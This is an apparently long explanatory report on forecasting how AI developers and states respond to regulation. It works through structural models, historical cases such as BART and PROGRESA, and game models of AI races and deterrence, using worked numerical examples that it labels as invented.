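An invented example shows what counting responses does to an estimate. A new safety rule would cost each of 50 firms $2 million, so the static cost is $100 million. But once the rule applies, 35 firms find a cheaper way to comply, at $1.4 million each. Ten restructure their products to fall outside the rule, at $0.5 million each. The other five withdraw their products, and their users lose $4 million per product. The total cost is

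(35 × 1.4) + (10 × 0.5) + (5 × 4) = $74 million

The rule now looks 26% cheaper, but it covers 30% fewer firms. The total cost per complying firm has risen from $2 million to about $2.1 million. Users bear $20 million of the cost, up from none in the static estimate.

Suppose also that the rule prevents $3 million of harm at each firm that complies. The net benefit then depends on which responses the analyst counts and where.

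| What the analyst counts | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No responses | $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Responses in the costs only | $150 million | $74 million | $76 million |
| Responses in both | $105 million | $74 million | $31 million |
| The same, plus harm avoided because five products are gone | $120 million | $74 million | $46 million |

The second row is the worst of the four. Its cost is more realistic than the first row's, but its benefits include protection from products that the rule no longer covers. An analyst should therefore report benefits at the same level of response as costs, even if this means using a static figure for both.

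Whether she needs to count the responses depends on the decision. If the legislature is choosing between this rule and no rule, she doesn't, because the rule has a positive net benefit in all four rows. But suppose there is also a lighter rule that costs each firm $1.2 million, prevents $2 million of harm at each and leads no firm to restructure or withdraw. Its net benefit is $40 million. The stricter rule has a higher net benefit in the static comparison but a lower one in the third row, so the responses now matter. In the fourth row the stricter rule is better again, so she also has to find out whether the withdrawn products were dangerous.

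A useful rule of thumb is to count a response when it could change the ranking of the options. As in the audit of the model count, she can first work out how large a response would reverse the result. The stricter rule is ahead by $10 million in the static figures. Each firm that restructures turns a net benefit of $1 million into a cost of $0.5 million, which reduces that lead by $1.5 million, so the stricter rule falls behind if at least seven of the 50 firms restructure.

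The rule of thumb has limits. A regulator that has already chosen a rule can't use a ranking of options to work out how many firms to inspect. An analyst who favours one option can look harder for responses that hurt the others, so she should apply the same list of responses to every option. She can also test only the responses that occur to her. Analysts who assessed the American chip controls in 2022 could have checked every response on their lists and still missed China's restrictions on minerals.

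## Forecasting from models of individual decisions

An analyst who decides to count a response still has to predict it, often for a rule that nobody has faced before. One way is to build a *structural model*, which describes the decisions behind the data instead of only the pattern they produce. This was the constructive side of Lucas's argument. The work has four steps:

1. Write down what each actor wants, what it knows and what it can choose.
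2. Use choices from before the policy to estimate the quantities in that description, such as how much weight people give to cost.
3. Change the rule in the model and keep those quantities the same.
4. Work out what the actors would choose under the new rule.

### A company deciding whether to launch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies are deciding which products to launch in a country. For each product, an analyst estimates g, the expected revenue minus the cost of launching (translation and customer support, for example), in millions of dollars. Companies also have reasons she can't observe, so they don't launch every product with a positive g. A common assumption about those reasons gives

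share of products launched = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × g))

where b measures how strongly g influences the decision. In the past, companies launched 73% of products with a g of 1 and 88% of those with a g of 2. Both figures fit a b of 1.

A new rule adds $1 million to the cost of launching each product. The rule lowers g to 1 for products that had a g of 2, so the analyst forecasts that companies will launch 73% of them. A static estimate would still be 88%.

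No company in her data paid a compliance cost, so she can forecast its effect only by assuming that a dollar spent on compliance deters a company as much as a dollar spent on translation. She also assumes that b stays the same, which makes it the model's structural parameter. But b might change if companies began withholding products to pressure the regulator, because their decisions would then depend less on what each product earned.

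Expectations enter the model through g. If companies think there is a 50% chance that the government will repeal the rule before it costs them anything, the expected cost is $0.5 million and they launch 82%.

### Commuters in San Francisco

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used this kind of model to forecast how many commuters would take BART, a railway then under construction around San Francisco. Planners at the time relied on *gravity models*, which divide a city into zones and predict the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time. McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine (2002) that such models could predict little about a new kind of transport.

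His team instead surveyed individual travellers about their trips and the alternatives they had, including waiting times and the distance to a bus stop. The team used their choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. It could then describe BART by the same features and calculate how many people would choose it. The team interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

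| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART's share was about 15%. McFadden's was far closer, but it was partly luck that it matched the actual share almost exactly. His other three predictions were off by between 1.2 and 4.1 percentage points, and an error of even two points on BART would have been a third of its share. McFadden says in ACCESS Magazine that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons," because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus.

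The model's form may have contributed to the error about buses. In the simplest models of this kind, a new option takes the same proportion of travellers from every existing one. If BART attracted a larger proportion of bus passengers than of drivers, such a model would predict too many people on buses and too few driving alone, as McFadden's did.

Rail forecasts did not improve much afterwards. According to Transfers Magazine (2019), in 1989 Don Pickrell compared forecasts with actual ridership for ten federally funded rail projects and found that the forecasts were too high by 65% on average. ACCESS Magazine notes that few later forecasts came close to actual ridership, even though anyone could have used McFadden's models. McFadden attributes part of BART's official figure to boosterism, and a better model would not correct that.

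### School subsidies in Mexico

In 1997 Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of a family's income. To measure the effect, the government randomly assigned 506 villages either to receive the programme or to serve as a comparison.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the result using only data on families that had not received the subsidy. (The figures here are from the working paper. The final version appeared in 2006.) The price of school did not vary between families, so Todd and Wolpin could not observe how parents responded to cheaper schooling. But a child in school gives up wages, and children could earn more in some places than in others. Todd and Wolpin used parents' response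 to these lost wages to infer how they would respond to a subsidy, much as the analyst in the launch example uses translation costs.

In their model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child will attend school, work or stay at home. They consider how each choice will affect the family later. The predicted attendance rates for children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages were within one percentage point of the actual rates, about 75% for girls and 77% for boys.

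The model was less accurate about the subsidy's effect. It predicted that attendance among girls in the subsidised villages would rise by 10.1 percentage points, within the experiment's range of 7.9 to 10.3, which depended on the method of calculation. It predicted a similar rise for boys, but the experimental estimates for them were smaller, and most could have been due to chance. The model could still be right about boys' attendance with the subsidy because it tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points. A conditional forecast can therefore be accurate when the forecast of the effect is not, even in one of the method's best-known successes.

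Predictions were worst for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The model put their attendance 7 to 8 points too high.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare policies that Mexico had not tried. Paying only for grade 6 and above, with larger payments to keep the total cost per family the same, would raise the programme's gain in schooling by about a quarter. An income grant of 5,000 pesos a year with no attendance requirement would achieve only a fifth of the original gain, at roughly ten times the cost. The experiment tested a single schedule of payments, so it could neither produce these estimates nor confirm them. Its results give some reason to trust the forecast for a modified school subsidy, but less for an unconditional grant.

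Todd and Wolpin also had to assume that families in the comparison villages didn't expect to join the programme later, though many of those villages eventually joined. They found no strong sign that families had anticipated this, since the model fitted attendance about equally well before and after the programme began.

### Airline mergers

Competition authorities use structural models to predict whether a merger will raise prices. An economist estimates how customers choose between companies. She then infers each company's costs from its prices, assuming that it chose those prices to maximise profit. Finally, she changes the ownership in the model to reflect the merger and calculates the new prices.

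For example, suppose two airlines each earn $40 per passenger, and a quarter of the passengers who would leave the first airline after a fare increase would switch to the second. Once the airlines merge, the combined company recovers an average of $10 for each passenger who leaves the first airline. Raising the fare therefore costs the company less than it would have cost the first airline alone, so the model predicts a higher fare.

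Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared such predictions with actual fares after five American airline mergers of the 1980s. The standard methods did not generally forecast the new fares accurately. Peters concluded that much of the difference arose because airlines did not compete as the model assumed. The working-paper version, which covered six mergers, was more favorable to the method. It found that the simulations could account for a large part of the price changes, and that changes in costs or in the airlines' conduct generally explained most of the rest.

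The method probably worked better for commuters and parents because each person can mostly ignore what any other individual does. An airline watches its rivals' fares, and a merger may change how aggressively the remaining airlines compete, but the usual simulation assumes they compete as they did before. AI developers also react to their rivals, so a model that treats each developer's decision separately will miss some of their response.

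### Models against natural experiments

Economists disagree about how much to trust structural models. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that empirical economics had become more credible because researchers relied more on experiments and on *natural experiments*, in which some event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. They thought economists studying mergers should pay more attention to how prices changed after earlier mergers, and less to simulations that depended on many assumptions.

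Michael Keane, a defender of structural models, answered that natural experiments also depend on assumptions about behaviour, which researchers often leave unstated. He also argued that researchers cannot use data to predict the effects of a new policy without some theory of why people acted as they did.

Todd and Wolpin concede to critics that economists commonly adjust a structural model until it fits the data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence that the model is right. But they point out that anyone who extrapolates from a natural experiment to untried policies faces the same problem.

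Keane makes the stronger argument for using a model of individual decisions to forecast the effects of a first law on training compute, because there is no earlier law whose effects an analyst could measure. But Angrist and Pischke have the stronger argument about how much confidence to place in such a forecast. The Mexican model was credible because it was tested against a randomised experiment, and no comparable test exists for any model of AI developers.

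Some policy questions need much less than a full model. Marschak, whose 1953 essay Lucas cited, gave the example of forecasting how a monopolist will respond to a tax on its product. If the tax has changed often and the new rate is within the past range, past data on taxes and output may be enough. If there has never been a tax, the forecaster needs to know about demand and costs separately. Likewise, the analyst in the launch example needs b and the compliance cost to forecast how many products will reach the country. She doesn't need to know why customers want them, unless the government also asks how much those customers would lose.

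### Structural estimates for chips

Building a structural model of the chip market requires data on prices, costs and many choices, preferably made under different rules. Two recent studies use detailed data on the factories that make chips for design companies such as Nvidia.

In *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, Zhuo and Tiew model this market as a series of auctions in which manufacturers bid for each buyer's order. They estimated the manufacturers' costs from data for 2004 to 2015, then simulated an export control like the one the United States imposed in 2022. The simulated control barred the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling its most advanced generations of chips to buyers in mainland China, which reduced its profit over about eleven years by roughly $6 billion, or 8%.

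The simulation assumes that buyers want the same number of chips at any price and can't switch to an older generation, and that rival manufacturers keep the factories they had. Chinese manufacturers therefore can't respond to the control by building more capacity, and Chinese buyers can't stock up in advance. These assumptions are less damaging for Zhuo and Tiew's question of where TSMC should put a factory, but they would be a serious problem for someone who used the model to forecast China's supply of chips.

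Zhuo and Tiew avoided more recent data because they thought policy had changed so often since late 2014 that the market had probably not settled, which would make their estimates unreliable. Data from a stable period are easier to use, but they predate the policies that governments now want to evaluate. Zhuo and Tiew also describe a 2024 model by Miao that makes a different compromise. Its manufacturers can choose whether to adopt better technology, but they can change their capacity at any time without delay or friction, which real chip factories can't do.

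In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) include a response that matters for export controls: manufacturers' costs fall as they gain experience. They estimate a learning rate of about 22%, which by the usual definition means that costs fall by 22% each time experience doubles. If a control brought a Chinese manufacturer enough extra orders to quadruple its experience, its costs would fall to 0.78 × 0.78, or about 61%, of their previous level.

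Experience in this model also spreads between countries, so a Chinese manufacturer benefits when Taiwan gains experience making chips. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this happens through shared customers, suppliers and technology licences, and they warn that companies can cut it off. Export controls are meant to cut it off too, so a forecaster who kept the estimate of these spillovers fixed when predicting their effects would be making the mistake Lucas described, despite using a structural model. Goldberg and colleagues also assume one manufacturer per country and buyers who do not look ahead, and they leave simulations of subsidies to future work.

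Neither study estimates demand for finished AI chips in China. Sales records miss much of that demand, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. A model fitted to legal sales would therefore underestimate demand.

### Structural estimates for AI services

Economists have only begun to estimate the quantities that a model of individual decisions would need for AI services. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that a 10% higher price reduces the use of an AI model by slightly more than 10% in the short run, a result they call preliminary. They compared companies that offer the same openly available model at different prices. Customers can easily switch between such companies, so total demand would probably fall by less if a law raised every provider's prices.

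Demand also varies a lot between models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some releases mainly attract new users while others take users from competitors, and that many apps use several models at once. If a developer withheld a model from a country, some use might disappear if the model mainly attracted new users, but customers might just return to a rival if it mainly took them from competitors. Fradkin's data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models that accounts for just under 1% of the market for running them, according to Nagle and Yue (2025).

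Costs are even harder to estimate. Economists using merger models infer them from prices by assuming that companies maximise profit, but Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* suggests that AI providers are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. Suppose a provider charges $3 for a million tokens, and an economist infers from customers' price sensitivity that a profit-maximising company would charge a third more than its costs, so she estimates the cost at $2.25. If the provider is selling at a loss to win customers, the true cost could be $4, and she will badly underestimate how close the provider is to withdrawing the product.

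On the training side, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models how a developer might choose its training run to maximise profit. The price the developer can charge depends on the model's quality and the number of tokens sold, and one parameter controls how quickly extra quality stops adding to demand. This work is still theoretical, but an estimate of that parameter would help show how much a developer loses by shrinking a model to stay under a compute threshold.

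### Too few developers

Very few companies develop the largest models, so estimates of how they make decisions would be imprecise even with perfect data on prices and costs. If ten developers each face the same decision once and eight of them launch, the underlying launch rate could plausibly be anything from 44% to 97%. Counting repeated decisions by the same company helps less than the larger sample suggests, because those decisions are related. For instance, GovAI's 375 model releases come from only four companies.

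Costs are also changing quickly. A developer that trained one large model in 2024 and another in 2026 faced different chip prices, methods, rivals and laws, so an economist can't easily tell which of these differences changed its decision. By contrast, Todd and Wolpin could compare thousands of Mexican families in the same year.

Smaller companies that build products on these models are a more promising subject because there are many of them. The closest existing example is the model of app developers that Janssen and colleagues used to estimate the long-run effects of the GDPR.

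For the largest developers, a forecaster can still use a simple model with a range of values instead of an estimate. Suppose she knows that companies launch 88% of some kind of product today but can only guess that b lies between 0.5 and 2. A $1 million compliance cost would then reduce the share to between 50% and 82%. To narrow the range, she could study how launches vary with other costs, such as translation. She could also ask companies what they would do in carefully described hypothetical situations, a method that McFadden says has greatly improved forecasts for new products. The commuters he studied had little reason to mislead him, but a developer that expects its answer to influence the law has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

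## Game models of AI developers and states

Unlike McFadden's commuters, AI developers and governments have to anticipate one another's choices. A developer's best release date depends on its rivals' plans, and a government's best export rule depends on how other governments will respond. Economists model such situations as *games*, which specify the players, what each knows and can do, and what each gains from every combination of choices. The usual forecast is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

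In a game, a policy that applies to one player can change what every player does. Suppose a law requires one developer to test its models for longer. Its rivals may use the delay to test more carefully too, or they may hurry to take the lead.

### Denial and retaliation

An invented game between two states shows how much a forecast can depend on a single number. One state, the denier, can cut off the other's supply of a technology. The other state, the target, can accept this or retaliate. If the target retaliates, the denier can hold firm or concede. Holding firm lowers the denier's payoff by c.

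| What happens | Denier's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No denial | 0 | 0 |
| Denial, and the target accepts | 10 | −10 |
| Denial and retaliation, and the denier holds firm | 10 − c | −13 |
| Denial and retaliation, and the denier concedes | −2 | −1 |

The forecaster starts from the last decision. If c is 14, the denier gets −4 by holding firm and −2 by conceding, so it would concede. The target foresees this and retaliates, losing 1 instead of the 10 it would lose by accepting. The denier therefore does better by doing nothing. If c is 6, the denier gets 4 by holding firm, so it would hold firm. The target would then lose 13 by retaliating, so it accepts, and the denier gets 10.

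The outcome changes at c = 12, where holding firm and conceding both give −2. A static estimate assumes that the target accepts, so it gives 10 for any c. Using an average value of c can mislead just as badly. If c is equally likely to be 6 or 14, the average is 10, and a forecaster who uses it will confidently predict successful denial. But if the states know the true value, there is an even chance that c is 14 and the denier won't try.

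The absence of retaliation also doesn't show that retaliation would do the denier little harm. If c is 11, the denier would get −1 by holding firm, which is still better than conceding, so the target accepts rather than retaliating.

Suppose instead that c is 6 but the target doesn't know this, and thinks the denier will concede with probability q. Retaliating gives the target an expected payoff of −q − 13 × (1 − q), which is better than −10 if q is above one quarter. If q is 30%, the target retaliates and the denier holds firm, so the denier gets 4 and the target gets −13. Both would have been better off if the target had known c. In a real dispute, such as the one over China's mineral controls, a forecaster therefore has to estimate both each government's costs and what the other government believes about them.

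### Races in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

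Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the chance of disaster rises by ε. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Teams are therefore less careful when they have more rivals or dislike them more. The table applies the model's formulas to an example in which μ is 3 and e is 1.

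| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that a policy makes three of the five teams leave the race. With five teams, each chose a safety level of 0.6. If the remaining two kept that level, the chance of disaster would still be 40%. In the new equilibrium they raise their safety level to 1, which eliminates the risk, so the policy's whole effect comes from their response.

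Knowledge is dangerous in this example because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding rivals has a less consistent effect. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

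Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states. The leader's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and more than 99% if m is 10. A decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting safety.

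Luck also changes how information affects the risk of a race. States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. So a law that reveals developers' capabilities to one another could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on decisiveness, which they acknowledge is difficult to quantify. A government could avoid some of this danger by collecting the information in confidence.

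States can also race because they overestimate a rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had four such missiles and it had 40, but by 1965 the United States had produced over 1,000. An analyst who knew the true capabilities in 1959 might have forecast a much slower American programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model as cases they hadn't chosen would.

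### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues asked in *To regulate or not* (2019) when a regulator should stop developers from cutting corners. Careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones (s now stands for speed), but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers in this model tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate an equilibrium.

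Suppose the race is short, the prize is 100, s is 1.5 and p is 60%. Two careful developers earn 50 each on average. A careless developer can run 1.5 races in the same time but keeps its winnings in only 40% of them, which multiplies its earnings by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| A careful developer earns | 50 | 0 |
| A careless developer earns | 60 | 30 |

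Each developer does better by being careless, whether its rival is careful or not, yet both would do better if both were careful, so a rule that enforces care helps them. Han and colleagues show that regulation is useful in short races when p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), here 33% and 78%. Above 78%, careful behaviour spreads without a regulator. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk, and enforcing care makes developers worse off. In long races, developers can instead be too careful, in which case a regulator should encourage more risk-taking.

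The conclusion that regulation can do harm depends on whose losses count. Welfare in this model is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out losses to the public. Han and colleagues get similar results when setbacks also hurt rivals, but this still counts only losses to developers. If p is 20%, two careless developers earn 60 each instead of 50, but each also suffers 0.3 setbacks in that time. If the harm to people outside the race is more than about 33 per setback, it outweighs the extra 10 each developer earns.

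### Adopting a risky technology slowly

A government may also worry about how fast companies adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy that can switch to a technology whose productivity grows faster but which may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they can be that none is coming. In the model's main example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

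It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, over about 40 years if its productivity grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it also makes the irreversible damage larger. Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of that damage. A tax can correct this if it equals the expected damage that firms ignore. For an industry that ignores damage as large as its own output, the tax at the start, as a share of that output, is

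(0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5)/(0.04 − g)

where 0.05 is the yearly rate at which a coming disaster arrives, 0.5 is the chance that the industry can't switch back, 0.04 is the discount rate and g is the technology's growth rate. The tax is 36% if g is 2.6% and 250% if g is 3.8%. Forecasters could easily disagree by that much about growth, and the disagreement would turn a heavy tax into a ban.

If the government can't set a separate tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date. But their model has no rival countries, so a country that waits can't be overtaken. They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use may speed up learning, in which case people would learn less by waiting.

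### Models from 2026

Researchers have recently studied, in several models, when competitors would slow down voluntarily, as Anthropic's chief executive urged in September 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Under a strategy called *pacing*, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far ahead of safety research, in which case both race. An agreement to slow down may therefore fail because it comes too late.

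*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This is nearly the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where ignorance was safest. The difference makes sense because a firm trying to cooperate needs to see whether its rival has paused. A forecaster judging a disclosure rule therefore needs to know whether developers are racing or trying to keep an agreement. The 2026 paper also applies its own model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, but the accord is too recent to show whether the model is right.

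*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when a moratorium would be in two states' own interests. It sets the safety level at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Suppose this means a 15% chance of disaster if the racing state wins, and that racing against an equal rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. The state will prefer to pause if it values losing safely at least a little over half as much as winning. If it values losing safely much less than that, it will race.

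Competition doesn't reduce safety in every game model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a language model provider that sells to competing companies, which build products on its model. Competition generally leads those companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. A rule aimed only at those companies could therefore fail to address the main shortfall.

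### The threat to sabotage AI projects

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that neither the United States nor China would let the other turn a lead in the AI race into lasting dominance. A threatened state would sabotage its rival's project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. If both states expected this, neither would start such a project. The three called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

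MIRI, a research institute that would prefer to stop advanced AI development much earlier, raises several objections in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The threat needs a clear trigger, and Hendrycks suggested using the point at which thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research. But developers are automating research gradually, so a state could approach that point without ever giving its rival a clear reason to attack.

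The rival also has to be able to see the other country's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that doing this reliably is harder than the proposal assumes. The proposal's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

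Sabotage might also only delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 100 from success and loses 10 from failure. The state will go ahead if its chance of success is above 10/110, or about 9%, so sabotage that cuts the chance from 60% to 30% won't deter it.

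*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that making AI projects very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage could make matters worse, because deterrence would then depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that superintelligence would create severe tension between states with or without the proposal. This is a fair answer to critics who blame the proposal for the tension, but it doesn't show that threats would stop a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's as precedents for sabotage. Neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are weak evidence about what the United States and China would do to each other.

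### Wargames and simulated players

A game model contains only the moves its author thought of. In a wargame, people play governments or companies and can try moves that nobody listed. MIRI's essay reports that in two tabletop exercises on AI, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed AI development on both sides but didn't stop it. A model in which states either race freely or deter each other would omit this outcome. The essay calls the exercises a limited sample, and they can't show how likely the outcome is.

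Role-playing may improve forecasts of conflicts. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared methods of predicting decisions in six real conflicts. Game theorists were right 37% of the time and people using unaided judgement 28%, while groups who acted out the conflicts reached the real decision 64% of the time. The sample was small, and none of the conflicts was about AI.

Researchers can also have language models play the parts, which is much cheaper. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier models play an AI race game that people had already played. The models followed more extreme policies than the people, whose choices varied more. A thousand simulated crises may therefore contain only a few styles of play, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the share that end in retaliation as the probability of retaliation.

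### Where the models' numbers come from

Most of the numbers that decide these models' results are assumptions.

| Model | What the result depends on | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity and the importance of capability | Assumed |
| Han and colleagues | The speed gained by cutting corners and the risk of a setback | Assumed |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Decisiveness | Assumed |
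| Acemoglu and Lensman | Growth, and the chance and size of a disaster | Growth from past trends and a consultancy's forecast, the chance from doubling a survey estimate of existential risk, the size assumed |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | The safety level of a state that races | Assumed |

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up to Han and colleagues' model, again sets the prize at 10,000 and the benefit of each intermediate advance at 4, but reusing these values doesn't make them better supported.

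Nobody seems to have tested any of these models against the outcome of an AI policy. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with people. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* uses, a safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move raises the risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their rival's previous move and were more likely to choose unsafe development when behind.

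This supports the idea that rivalry affects safety, but it doesn't fit every model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind avoids a risky technology until it catches up, if it isn't very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. Participants in an experiment also risk far less than a company or a state, so their choices can't supply the missing values.

The models also simplify the contest. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most of them assume a winner-takes-all race, although several advanced AI systems might coexist. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and acknowledges that the real race may have more than two. If the runner-up can still make good profits, developers have less reason to cut corners than these models suggest.

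Game models let every player respond to a policy, but they usually hold the players' payoffs fixed, and a policy can change those too. In the earlier race where no team knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 33% with μ at 1, three teams and an enmity (e) of 0.5. According to the formula, an export control that removes one team should reduce that chance to zero. But if the control also makes the remaining two teams see each other as enemies and raises e to 1, the chance rises to 50%. A forecaster who treated enmity as a structural parameter would have expected the control to make the race safe.

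## Writing the forecast so that it can be checked and revised

A forecast that a law "could lead some companies to delay their products" is hard to check, because almost any outcome fits it. Vague wording can also be misread. In 1961 the American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance," which he reportedly took to mean that it would probably succeed. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) retell this story in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* and cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

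Prominent experts have a reason to keep their forecasts vague. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?*, says they risk losing status if they give a number that turns out wrong, and gain little if it turns out right.

### What to write down

Suppose a country requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents. A forecaster wants to predict how many reports the government will get in two years from one large developer, which plans to launch a new model there when the law takes effect. Without the law, she expects no reports. All the numbers in this example are invented.

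| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy as announced | Announced on 1 March; covers models launched from the following 1 January |
| What the developer believes | An 80% chance that the law lasts two years; fines only for repeated failures |
| Responses | Launch on time and report (60%); launch a year late and report (30%); don't launch (10%) |
| Effect of each response | 40, 20 and 0 reports |
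| Expected effect | 30 reports |
| Break-even | The law is worth its cost if the expected number is at least 20 |
| Early sign | No invitation to local companies to test the model by 1 September |

The expected effect is (0.6 × 40) + (0.3 × 20) + (0.1 × 0) = 30 reports, or 75% of the static estimate of 40. None of the three responses produces 30 reports, so the forecast should give the figure for each response as well as the average.

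The break-even line shows which disagreements matter. If the chance of a late launch stays at 30%, the chance of no launch would have to rise from 10% to 35% before the expected number fell to 20. A critic who puts the chance of no launch at 20% can still support the law.

The forecast should state the developer's beliefs because they may change even if the law doesn't. If the government hints that it will repeal the law, a reader can then see which assumption has failed and revise the probabilities that depend on it.

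The forecast should count launches from the date of the announcement. This law covers only models launched from January, so the developer could launch in December and report nothing. Someone who started counting in January would see no covered model and might conclude that the developer had kept its model out of the country, although people there were already using it. A real forecast would need a probability for an early launch, another for launching on time without reporting, and a few percent for responses nobody has thought of.

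### Choosing early signs

A useful sign is much more likely under some responses than under others. Suppose the developer usually invites local companies to test a model a few months before launch. The forecaster thinks that the chance of no invitation by 1 September is 10% if the developer will launch on time, 80% if it will launch late and 90% if it won't launch. If no invitation comes, the chance of a launch on time falls from 60% to

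(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 15%

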